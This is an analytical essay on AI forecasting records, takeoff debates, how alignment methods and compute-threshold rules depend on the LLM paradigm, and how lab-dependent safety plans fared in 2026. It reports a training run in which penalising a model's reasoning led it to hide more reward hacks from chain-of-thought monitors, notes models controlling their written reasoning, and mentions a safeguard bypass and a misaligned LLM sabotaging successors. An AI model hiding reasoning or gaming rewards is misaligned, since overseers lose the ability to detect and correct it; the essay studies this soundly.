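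Todd attributes some of his error to how he read scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two percentage points, but if the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor, it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had also assumed a pace midway between the slow trend before 2024 and the fast one after it. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, expected even slower progress. The heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

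These misses concern ability and revenue, are mostly in the same direction, and come from an unusual period. Forecasts for 2025 were more mixed. Respondents to one survey expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software bugs, by the end of that year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, has graded its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Fewer than half were fully right, although most looked only a year ahead.

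### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* on the LessWrong forum in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It narrates each year from 2022 to 2026. Scott Alexander, his later co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. Alexander is a sympathetic reader, but the forecast is detailed enough for others to check against events.

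| Claim in *What 2026 Looks Like* | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 the largest training run has used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Aggregate trend | Close to outside estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra |
| Developers get more from models by chaining many steps of text together | Design | Right |
| In 2024 companies refine their models rather than train much bigger ones | Design | Roughly right |
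| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | Timing | Too late; Meta's Cicero came close in 2022 |
| The age of the AI assistant begins in 2026 | Route into use | Right, though chatbots spread earlier |
| AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate territories by 2026 | Route into use | Wrong so far |

Kokotajlo's wrong predictions were mostly about society. Second Thoughts, a blog critical of his later work, quotes one of its authors acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had the same weakness. Kokotajlo's accuracy about AI design is much more unusual, and he achieved it by assuming that the methods of 2020 would keep working.

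Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried again with a larger team in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an invented company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, and many readers mistook 2027 for their prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also says a vague story is more likely to be true but harder to learn from.

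| Claim in *AI 2027* | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | Aggregate trend | 74.5% |
| The top company earns $18 billion a year at the end of 2025 | Aggregate trend | About $20 billion |
| The top company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Aggregate trend | About $65 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Timing | October 2025 |
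| Assistants that order food or fill in budgets struggle to catch on in 2025 | Route into use | Right |
| Coding agents take over quickly in early 2026 | Route into use | Right, according to Alexander |
| OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Leading actor | The lead was zero to two months |
| AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast by about April 2027 | Shape of change | Five months early, on one reading of METR's study |

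Most of these verdicts come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), in which the forecasters graded their own predictions. They concluded that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to roughly 75% in July, and by August the range was 70% to 90%.

The overall figure depends on how they average. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which they consider less important, so they averaged within categories first, which gives 65%. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The time horizon forecast is even harder to grade. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of their model from April 2025, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published curve, because that curve contained an error. A grader could reasonably call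 the same forecast accurate or about 50% too fast.

Second Thoughts objects that the 65% relies on benchmark scores and data centres, which don't directly measure what AI can do for people. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and its authors estimated that this effect had reached only 17% of the predicted level. A reply under the article points out that revenue, which is hard to dismiss as artificial, had since overtaken the forecast. The critic was right about the evidence at the time, but nine months after the February grading, the forecasters believed that research was speeding up ahead of schedule.

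*AI 2027* described 21 months of progress before takeoff began. At 65% of that pace, takeoff would begin in late 2027, and at 75%, in about August 2027. In February, its authors calculated a later date, mid-2028, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Their median forecasts have moved a lot since.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
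| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | End of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

The April row is from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last two are from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The milestone became harder between April and August, so the forecasts moved more than they appear to. All the authors now think that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

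During 2025 the same forecasters had moved their forecasts later. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, and they publish every revision. But the best-documented forecast in the field still moved more than a year later and then more than a year earlier within about 18 months. Any one of these medians would have been revised before a three-year project based on it was finished.

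The other well-known scenario of the period, *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of its main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade as the leaders pulled away and kept their methods secret. According to the scorecard, this miss matters more than its single entry suggests, because the essay's argument about competition with China depends on the US keeping its lead.

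### Which lab leads

Even people who were right about much else have been poor at forecasting which lab would lead. *AI 2027* did not name a company but still got the size of the lead wrong. Yudkowsky imagined that a small team might build the decisive system almost alone. Instead, a few companies with billions of dollars have kept overtaking one another.

| Date | Leading public model | Developer | Measure |
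|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | General agreement |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | Users' votes in Chatbot Arena |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Artificial Analysis |
| Late October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Artificial Analysis |
| Mid-November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis |

The table leaves out several changes in the lead between these dates. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, when only selected users had access to it. By November 17 Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, so a forecast made at the end of October that the leader would stay the same would have been wrong within three weeks.

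A forecast that named a group of leading companies would have done much better than one that named a single company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have supplied nearly all the leading models since 2023, and someone who predicted in 2024 that one of the three would be ahead at the end of 2026 would have been right. This resembles crystalline silicon's long lead in solar power. Whether a forecast about the group is useful depends on what a planner needs to know.

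Public rankings also leave out models that labs have not released. One reader of the February grading had expected a company to use its best model in secret for months, but noticed that customers now seemed to get new coding models after only about a month. Labs also specialise, so the best model for mathematics may not be the best for writing software. With leads this short, there may be no single leading lab.

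### Three predictions about takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky expected one system to improve itself from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps within days or weeks, before the rest of the world could respond. Hanson expected brain emulations to come first and the gains to spread through the whole economy as many firms traded tools and ideas. He still argued that growth could be fast, because the world economy had grown far faster after the arrival of farming and again after industry, and another such change could make it double within weeks or months.

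Armstrong and colleagues test Hanson's pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. A different climate could have delayed farming, and Europe without large coal reserves might have industrialised later. If the dates could easily have been different, a formula fitted to them shouldn't be able to predict the date of the next revolution. Moore's law does better on this test, because it's hard to think of a small accident that would have broken it without also ending industrial society.

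In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano took a position between the two and made a testable prediction. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and the world economy grows at about 3%. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system that is excellent at improving AI, people will already be using one that is merely good at it.

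The best evidence so far is from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate was that abilities were advancing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

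Lifland and colleagues convert these figures into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for AI that replaces human AI researchers. This method is risky because the matching futures are the few in which everything was already moving unusually fast, and they could be a poor guide to what comes next if the model is wrong about something else. When the team also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

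Hanson's forecast of who would take part in a takeoff has so far been more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Several companies are close together in the lead, and all of them depend on outside suppliers of chips. But Hanson was wrong about emulations, and the gains are much more concentrated than in the economy he described. METR's finding also fits Christiano's reasoning, since AI appears to be speeding up research well before it can replace the researchers. Yudkowsky can fairly answer that his claim was about what happens once AI can replace them, which nobody has observed.

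Christiano's 2018 prediction about world output is still unresolved. Todd notes that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If that happened and output then doubled within a year, the slower doubling he predicted would hardly have had time to come first. His current view therefore leaves a good deal of room for the 2018 prediction to fail.

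Critics of the short dates mostly accept METR's measurement but question what follows from it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the study covers only the automation of AI research, whereas people who expect a longer wait usually think the delay comes later, because superintelligence would need data from fields outside AI that can't be collected inside a lab. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration, in which case the acceleration wouldn't be self-reinforcing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against plans that work only if it arrives that year.

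Erdil and Kokotajlo debated the question in late November. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that this isn't a huge difference, and the outcome may not clearly show whose forecast was better. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, such an explosion before 2029 is 2.5 times as likely on his forecast as on Erdil's, while its absence is only 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's forecast as on his.

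## How alignment methods and rules depend on the way AI is built

When Christiano argued in 2016 for preparing for AI built with existing methods, nobody could test alignment techniques on anything like today's LLMs. Some techniques from that period are still in use, and some of today's would probably remain useful if LLMs were replaced. How much of each kind of work remains useful depends on which features of the AI system it relies on.

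| Kind of work | What it needs from the AI system | What would probably survive a new paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluations | It accepts tasks and acts in ways people can observe | Most of the tests, but less of what researchers infer from them |
| Interpretability | Researchers can record its internal computation, and few parts are active at once | The general methods, but not findings about particular models |
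| Training on human feedback | People can judge what it does, and training can change its behaviour | The method |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | It reasons in words, and the words reflect what it does | Very little |
| Mathematical theory of agents | It pursues goals | Nearly everything, if the theory applies at all |

A new technology can also remove the problem that a method was meant to solve. In the 1890s, New York had more than 100,000 horses and a serious manure problem. Cars soon replaced the horses, so the city no longer needed better ways to clear manure. Collisions were still a danger, but preventing them took new methods, such as traffic lights.

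### Testing what a system does

In a behavioural evaluation, researchers give a system a task and record what it does. They might ask it to find a flaw in some software, or give it a chance to cheat and see whether it does. They don't need to know how the system works inside, so they could run most existing tests on a system of an entirely new design. They could also reuse much of the software that automates testing, such as Petri, in which one AI model probes another in simulated conversations.

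The interpretation of test results is less likely to carry over. Capability tests are an exception, because a system that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, whatever its design. But a test of character is only useful if it predicts behaviour outside the test, and researchers know which tests do that mainly from experience with LLMs. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in LLMs might not predict how another kind of system behaves. A new system might also be better at recognising that it is being tested, although this is already a problem with LLMs.

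### Reading the internal computation

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern that researchers hope corresponds to one concept, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes most of the f values to zero, so only a few patterns out of many thousands apply at once. Researchers then look at which texts activate a pattern and guess what it represents.

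This formula doesn't require language or a transformer, but it does require a system that uses a small part of its knowledge at a time. Any general AI probably works this way, since a question about chemistry doesn't call for facts about opera. A more speculative hope is that different systems trained on the same world end up representing it in similar ways. If they do, researchers could translate the activity of an unfamiliar system into that of an LLM they already understand.

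The field has already been through one change of design. Chris Olah's team spent years studying networks that process images, then turned to transformers around 2021. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the team was starting again from roughly nothing. A reader objected that the team had made fast progress on transformers because its skills and ideas had carried over. These ideas included the circuit, a small group of connected parts that does a recognisable job, and the claim that different networks tend to learn similar circuits. Both accounts can be right, because knowing to look for circuits helps with text even though a catalogue of the parts that detect curves in photographs does not.

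### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI on tasks that people can judge but can't easily define, such as a good backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model then learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

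Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a clip that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance. The system practised whatever earned high scores. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips. The method also worked on Atari video games.

Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, with written passages in place of video clips. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Researchers kept the comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning, but added a first stage in which the model imitates good answers written by people. They also added a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, because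 models otherwise began producing strange text that the reward model overrated.

This is the best evidence that alignment work can outlast the systems it was developed on, but it is one success, picked in hindsight. Both kinds of system were also neural networks that learned by small adjustments to their parameters, and the next systems the method is applied to may differ more.

The method's main weakness also carried over to LLMs. In 2017 a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. LLMs trained on feedback learn to give answers that please the people rating them, including some wrong answers. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable and its work becomes harder for people to judge. Because it comes from the aggregate trend in capability, a planner can expect it under almost any paradigm.

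### Legible reasoning as a lucky accident

Developers introduced the chain of thought because models solve more problems when they write out the steps, not for safety. By 2024 they were training models to reason at length, and the readable record was a by-product. *307th's Shortform* calls the LLM paradigm lucky for alignment, partly because LLMs could speak long before they were capable enough to take over.

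Monitoring a chain of thought works only while the model reasons in words, needs to write them down to do anything difficult, and hasn't learned in training to leave out the incriminating parts. A model designed to reason in internal numbers would no longer meet the first condition. The second would weaken if models could do harder tasks without writing anything down. Training can teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning even without a change of paradigm.

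Google described such a failure in October 2026, in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and a longer technical report. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. The table gives figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The first two rows are scaled to start at 100.

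| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of hacking in the model's solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

If the signs of hacking reflect the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have seen a great improvement while its behaviour got worse. But nearly two thirds of the hacks still appeared in the reasoning, so monitoring it would still have been useful.

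The run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because models can also discover more hacks by training for longer. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and other developers could adopt the same norm.

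Developers may not notice when legibility is at risk. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its own written reasoning than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet. A model with this ability could hide things more easily, though it won't necessarily do so.

### Theory and principles that outlast a paradigm

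Mathematical theory of agents starts from the other end. It asks what it means for any system to have a goal, or how a system could rewrite itself without changing its aims. In the standard theory of rational choice, for example, an agent picks the action with the highest expected value:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

P is the probability of each outcome and U is how much the agent values it. The agent could be a person, a company or a program of any design, so a new AI paradigm can't invalidate a theorem about such agents. But nobody knows how well these theorems describe real AI systems. An LLM may pursue different aims depending on its instructions, so it doesn't fit well the description of an agent with one fixed scale of values. And because the theory assumes so little about today's systems, researchers can't easily use those systems to test it.

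Wentworth defends a position between pure theory and work on current models. He uses whatever framework he has, but looks for principles simple and general enough to still hold when that framework is replaced. His example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. If the laws are the same everywhere in space, for instance, momentum is conserved. The principle carried over to quantum mechanics, although Noether's proof covered only classical physics and did not.

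Wentworth found that information passed along a long enough chain is either lost completely or preserved almost perfectly. If each person in a line passes on a yes-or-no answer with a 1% chance of reversing it, the answer is right 57% of the time after 100 people and about half the time after 500. Information survives a long chain only if everyone copies it almost exactly. Wentworth expects some version of this result to hold even if researchers come to define "information" and "distance" differently.

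He doesn't jump straight to the next paradigm, because there are too many possible ones and general principles help narrow the search. He also draws on five years at start-ups, where most code was replaced within about a year but knowledge about users lasted. In 2022 he expected the next AI paradigm to arrive in less than five years. That period is nearly over and LLMs still dominate, although reinforcement learning has changed how developers train them and what they can do.

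This advice is hard to follow because we don't know in advance which principles will last. Wentworth suggests simplicity and generality as guides but mostly trusts his instincts. But conservation of mass was also simple and general, and relativity showed that it was only approximately true.

In a later exchange with Wentworth, Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether safety research faces this problem. He argued that many fields advance through small improvements that are mostly independent of one another. For example, a better source of training data helps a model whichever optimiser its developers use, and medicine and mechanical engineering often work in a similar way. He accepted that paradigm shifts can invalidate much earlier work, but said they are rare in many fields. It wasn't obvious to him that one would hit AI safety before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

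Wentworth replied that a shift is certain to come before superintelligence, and that handing the problem to AI first wouldn't help. An AI assistant could produce research that looks good to people but fails on later systems, and people could only catch this if they understood what generalises beyond the current paradigm. Greenblatt answered that people wouldn't have to check every result if they had other good reasons to trust the AI's judgement. He thought careful use of current methods might reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, which is still high, but Wentworth found even that reduction implausible.

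So they disagree partly about whether the shift comes before or after AI takes over safety research, and partly about whether the order matters. Recent events support Greenblatt on the order. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that leading labs won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with more computing power, and in 2026 LLMs still do. LLMs are also doing a growing share of AI research. But this could also bring the next paradigm closer, since Greenblatt expects AIs doing research to find one on the way to wildly superhuman systems.

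### If the first dangerous AI is not an LLM

In 2026 a researcher who planned to work on aligning LLMs asked whether that work would still be worthwhile if the first AI able to take over were not an LLM. The alternatives included a system that learns mainly by updating a memory bank, a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic logic, and an AI that learns to act before it learns much about the world. The researcher concluded that work on LLMs would still help in two ways.

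The first is *direct transfer*, in which people apply the research to the new system by reusing tests or repeating experiments. In one study, researchers trained an LLM to have a hidden objective and had teams try to uncover it. Another study gave a model training tasks that it could cheat on and tracked how its behaviour changed in other situations. Neither design depends on the system being an LLM, and AI coding assistants could do much of the work to repeat them. The questions and methods from such studies may remain useful even if the new system produces different answers.

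The second is *indirect transfer*, in which LLMs help align their successors. LLMs will probably do much of the work of building those systems, so a misaligned one could sabotage the effort or pass its own aims on to the next system. A trustworthy LLM could monitor the new system and help researchers align it. The trustworthy LLM would also have to make an honest effort on work that nobody can easily check, rather than declare success too early.

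The same analysis raises three counterpoints. Some research depends on peculiarities of LLMs, most obviously work on the chain of thought. Other systems may generalise from their training differently than LLMs do, so repeating an experiment on them could reveal less about their general behaviour. And better-aligned LLMs are more useful for every purpose, including making AI more capable.

The conclusion also assumes that the new system isn't wildly superhuman and that people can train it to do specific things. Most of the direct transfer depends on the second assumption, because repeating an experiment usually means training the system to misbehave in a chosen way. No such system exists to test, so the estimate of how much would transfer comes from reading recent papers and judging which experiments researchers could repeat. The analysis doesn't compare LLM research with other uses of the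 same people's time.

Any move away from today's LLMs may also be gradual. Developers could add new kinds of layer to a transformer and slowly remove the old ones, or use an LLM as one component of a larger system. Much alignment research assumes only that the system learns, and Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes learning and search rather than LLMs in particular. Work on AI control, which tries to limit the harm a misaligned system can do, often assumes even less, and some of it would apply to anything that runs on a computer.

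### Rules that count training compute

Laws can depend on a paradigm too. Regulators wanted a simple way to identify the few most powerful models without burdening everyone else. Training compute, the number of operations used in training, was a convenient measure as long as bigger training runs reliably produced more capable models.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
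| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| US executive order of 2023, since rescinded | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with a revenue test for some duties | Transparency requirements |
| Treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 10²⁴ | A ban on the training run |

Reasoning models weaken this measure because they perform better when they use more computing power for each answer (inference compute). Toby Ord first set out the problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and warned that it could "derail" the use of these thresholds. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), says more cautiously that it could "potentially undermine" them. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with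 10²⁷. It would stay below every legal threshold in the table even though it performs like a model well above them.

The example relies on an estimate that ten times more inference compute is equivalent to three to ten times more training compute. By that estimate, 10,000 times more inference compute is equivalent to 81 to 10,000 times more training compute, a range that includes Ord's factor of 1,000. Few people would pay 10,000 times as much for every answer, but someone who wanted help with a weapon might pay that much for a handful of answers.

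*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests the argument on public results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The article estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the operations needs 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, more inference, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14. If either rate held over three tenfold reductions in training, a model trained with a thousandth of the operations would need between about 3,000 and 16,000 times more inference to get the same score.

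Ord's figure of 10,000 is inside that range, so the two roughly agree on the exchange rate but differ on how far the exchange can go. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training score higher at any given number. This makes a jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ look doubtful. A jump from just under a threshold to the equivalent of just over it is much easier, and may be enough to get round a rule with a single cut-off.

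Extra inference also substitutes for training better on some tasks than others. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, one trained with about nine times as much computing power as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens, while on a test of customer service the smaller one gained more. If this pattern is general, extra inference is a poor substitute for training when problems are hard, and many of the abilities that worry regulators probably involve solving hard problems. But the data are thin, mostly cover science, mathematics and programming, and leave out the common technique of generating many answers and keeping the best.

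Ord's second argument concerns inference during training. A lab can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Starting from random play, within 72 hours it could win 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody knows whether the method would work as well for general abilities. Under the EU's rules the extra computing would count as training, but the duties begin only when the model goes on the European market. Until then a lab could have a far stronger model than outsiders realise.

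Ruiloba Portilla considers this the harder argument to dismiss. Labs are building smaller models that are cheaper to run, and the cost of reaching a given score on one set of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, although the estimates vary enormously. Cheap inference makes the loop affordable, but it isn't possible to tell from public data whether any lab is running it.

For other reasons, training compute was already becoming a worse indicator of a model's ability. By McCandlish's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below California's threshold.

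Ord still wouldn't abandon the thresholds, because the most capable models are likely to use a lot of both kinds of compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly treats them as a useful first screen that can't work alone. One option is to add a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would cover more of the models the rule is meant for, but lose the simplicity that made the rule attractive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could report when a customer spends more on running a model than its developer spent on training it. That is more intrusive, because someone has to find out what the customer is using the computing for.

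A rule could instead apply to any model that shows certain abilities in tests. Ord notes that the EU's law already allows this and California's doesn't. Such a rule would depend much less on how developers build AI, since the tests would directly measure the abilities regulators care about. But regulators would have to decide how much inference compute to allow in the tests, and they would miss any ability that the tests failed to bring out.

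## How safety plans depend on the leading lab and the shape of takeoff

A law that requires tests of what a model can do applies to whichever company built it, but many other safety plans depend on a single company. A researcher might join Anthropic to study its unreleased models, for example, or an adviser might spend years earning the trust of OpenAI's executives. Some people hope to help the most careful lab get ahead so that it can slow down when the danger grows.

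Such plans rely on access to the lab's models, influence over its decisions, or a lead long enough to use some of it for safety work. Someone who tests models may need only access, but helping a careful lab slow down takes all three. If each had an independent 70% chance (an invented figure) of lasting three years, the chance that all three lasted would be only 34%. They probably aren't independent, because executives whose lab has fallen behind may also stop listening to people who want it to slow down.

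### Losing access to the models

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two strongest models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

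The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the government acted after researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover and potentially exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

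The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 went only to government-approved US organisations. An 18-day interruption would hardly matter to a three-year project, although nobody knew in June how long it would last. The nationality rule is more worrying for safety work. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the order's wording would have covered most of the institute's staff. Foreign safety researchers at Anthropic lost access along with the customers.

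Working with several American labs would have given only partial protection. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised a "voluntary" framework for such models in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. An evaluator outside the US can't plan around the framework without access to its terms.

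### Losing influence over decisions

A lab can use its contracts to try to influence how governments use AI. Anthropic let the US military use Claude but ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
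| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declares the company a supply-chain risk |
| March 6 | The Pentagon orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A judge in California blocks a parallel designation |
| September 25 | A federal appeals court upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |

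Most of these dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth argued that a company shouldn't be able to restrict the armed forces, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes him as saying that soldiers will not be hostage to the "ideological whims of Big Tech". The appeals court majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing.

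In about two months, Anthropic lost most of its influence over how the US military uses AI, so anyone who had counted on that influence could no longer rely on it. Anthropic could answer that it would also have had no influence if it had been willing to drop its terms under pressure. It kept its own models out of the uses it objected to, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying another company's models.

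Influence inside a lab can disappear even faster. On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter to the company's safety committees denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their worry that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

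ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives more of the researchers' side. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. The letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it thinks they did wrong, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

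Which account is right matters a lot to someone deciding whether to take such a job. If OpenAI is right, a careful employee can keep their influence by following the rules on confidential material. If the researchers are right, doing their jobs well put those jobs at risk, and influence from inside is worth much less than it appears. Either way, three people who had worked on keeping AI systems open to monitoring no longer have a say at OpenAI.

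### Having a lead worth spending

A lab that is two months ahead can stop for two months before an equally fast rival catches up. That isn't long enough for most safety projects. If the lab stops for six months to fix a serious flaw, it ends up four months behind, and the rival decides what to build next.

Leads in 2026 have been about this short, and the labs have kept overtaking one another. Even a short pause can be expensive, as OpenAI's leaders said in September about their own. A plan that relies on one lab's lead therefore has to work during the months when that lab is second or third, or be put on hold until the lab is first again.

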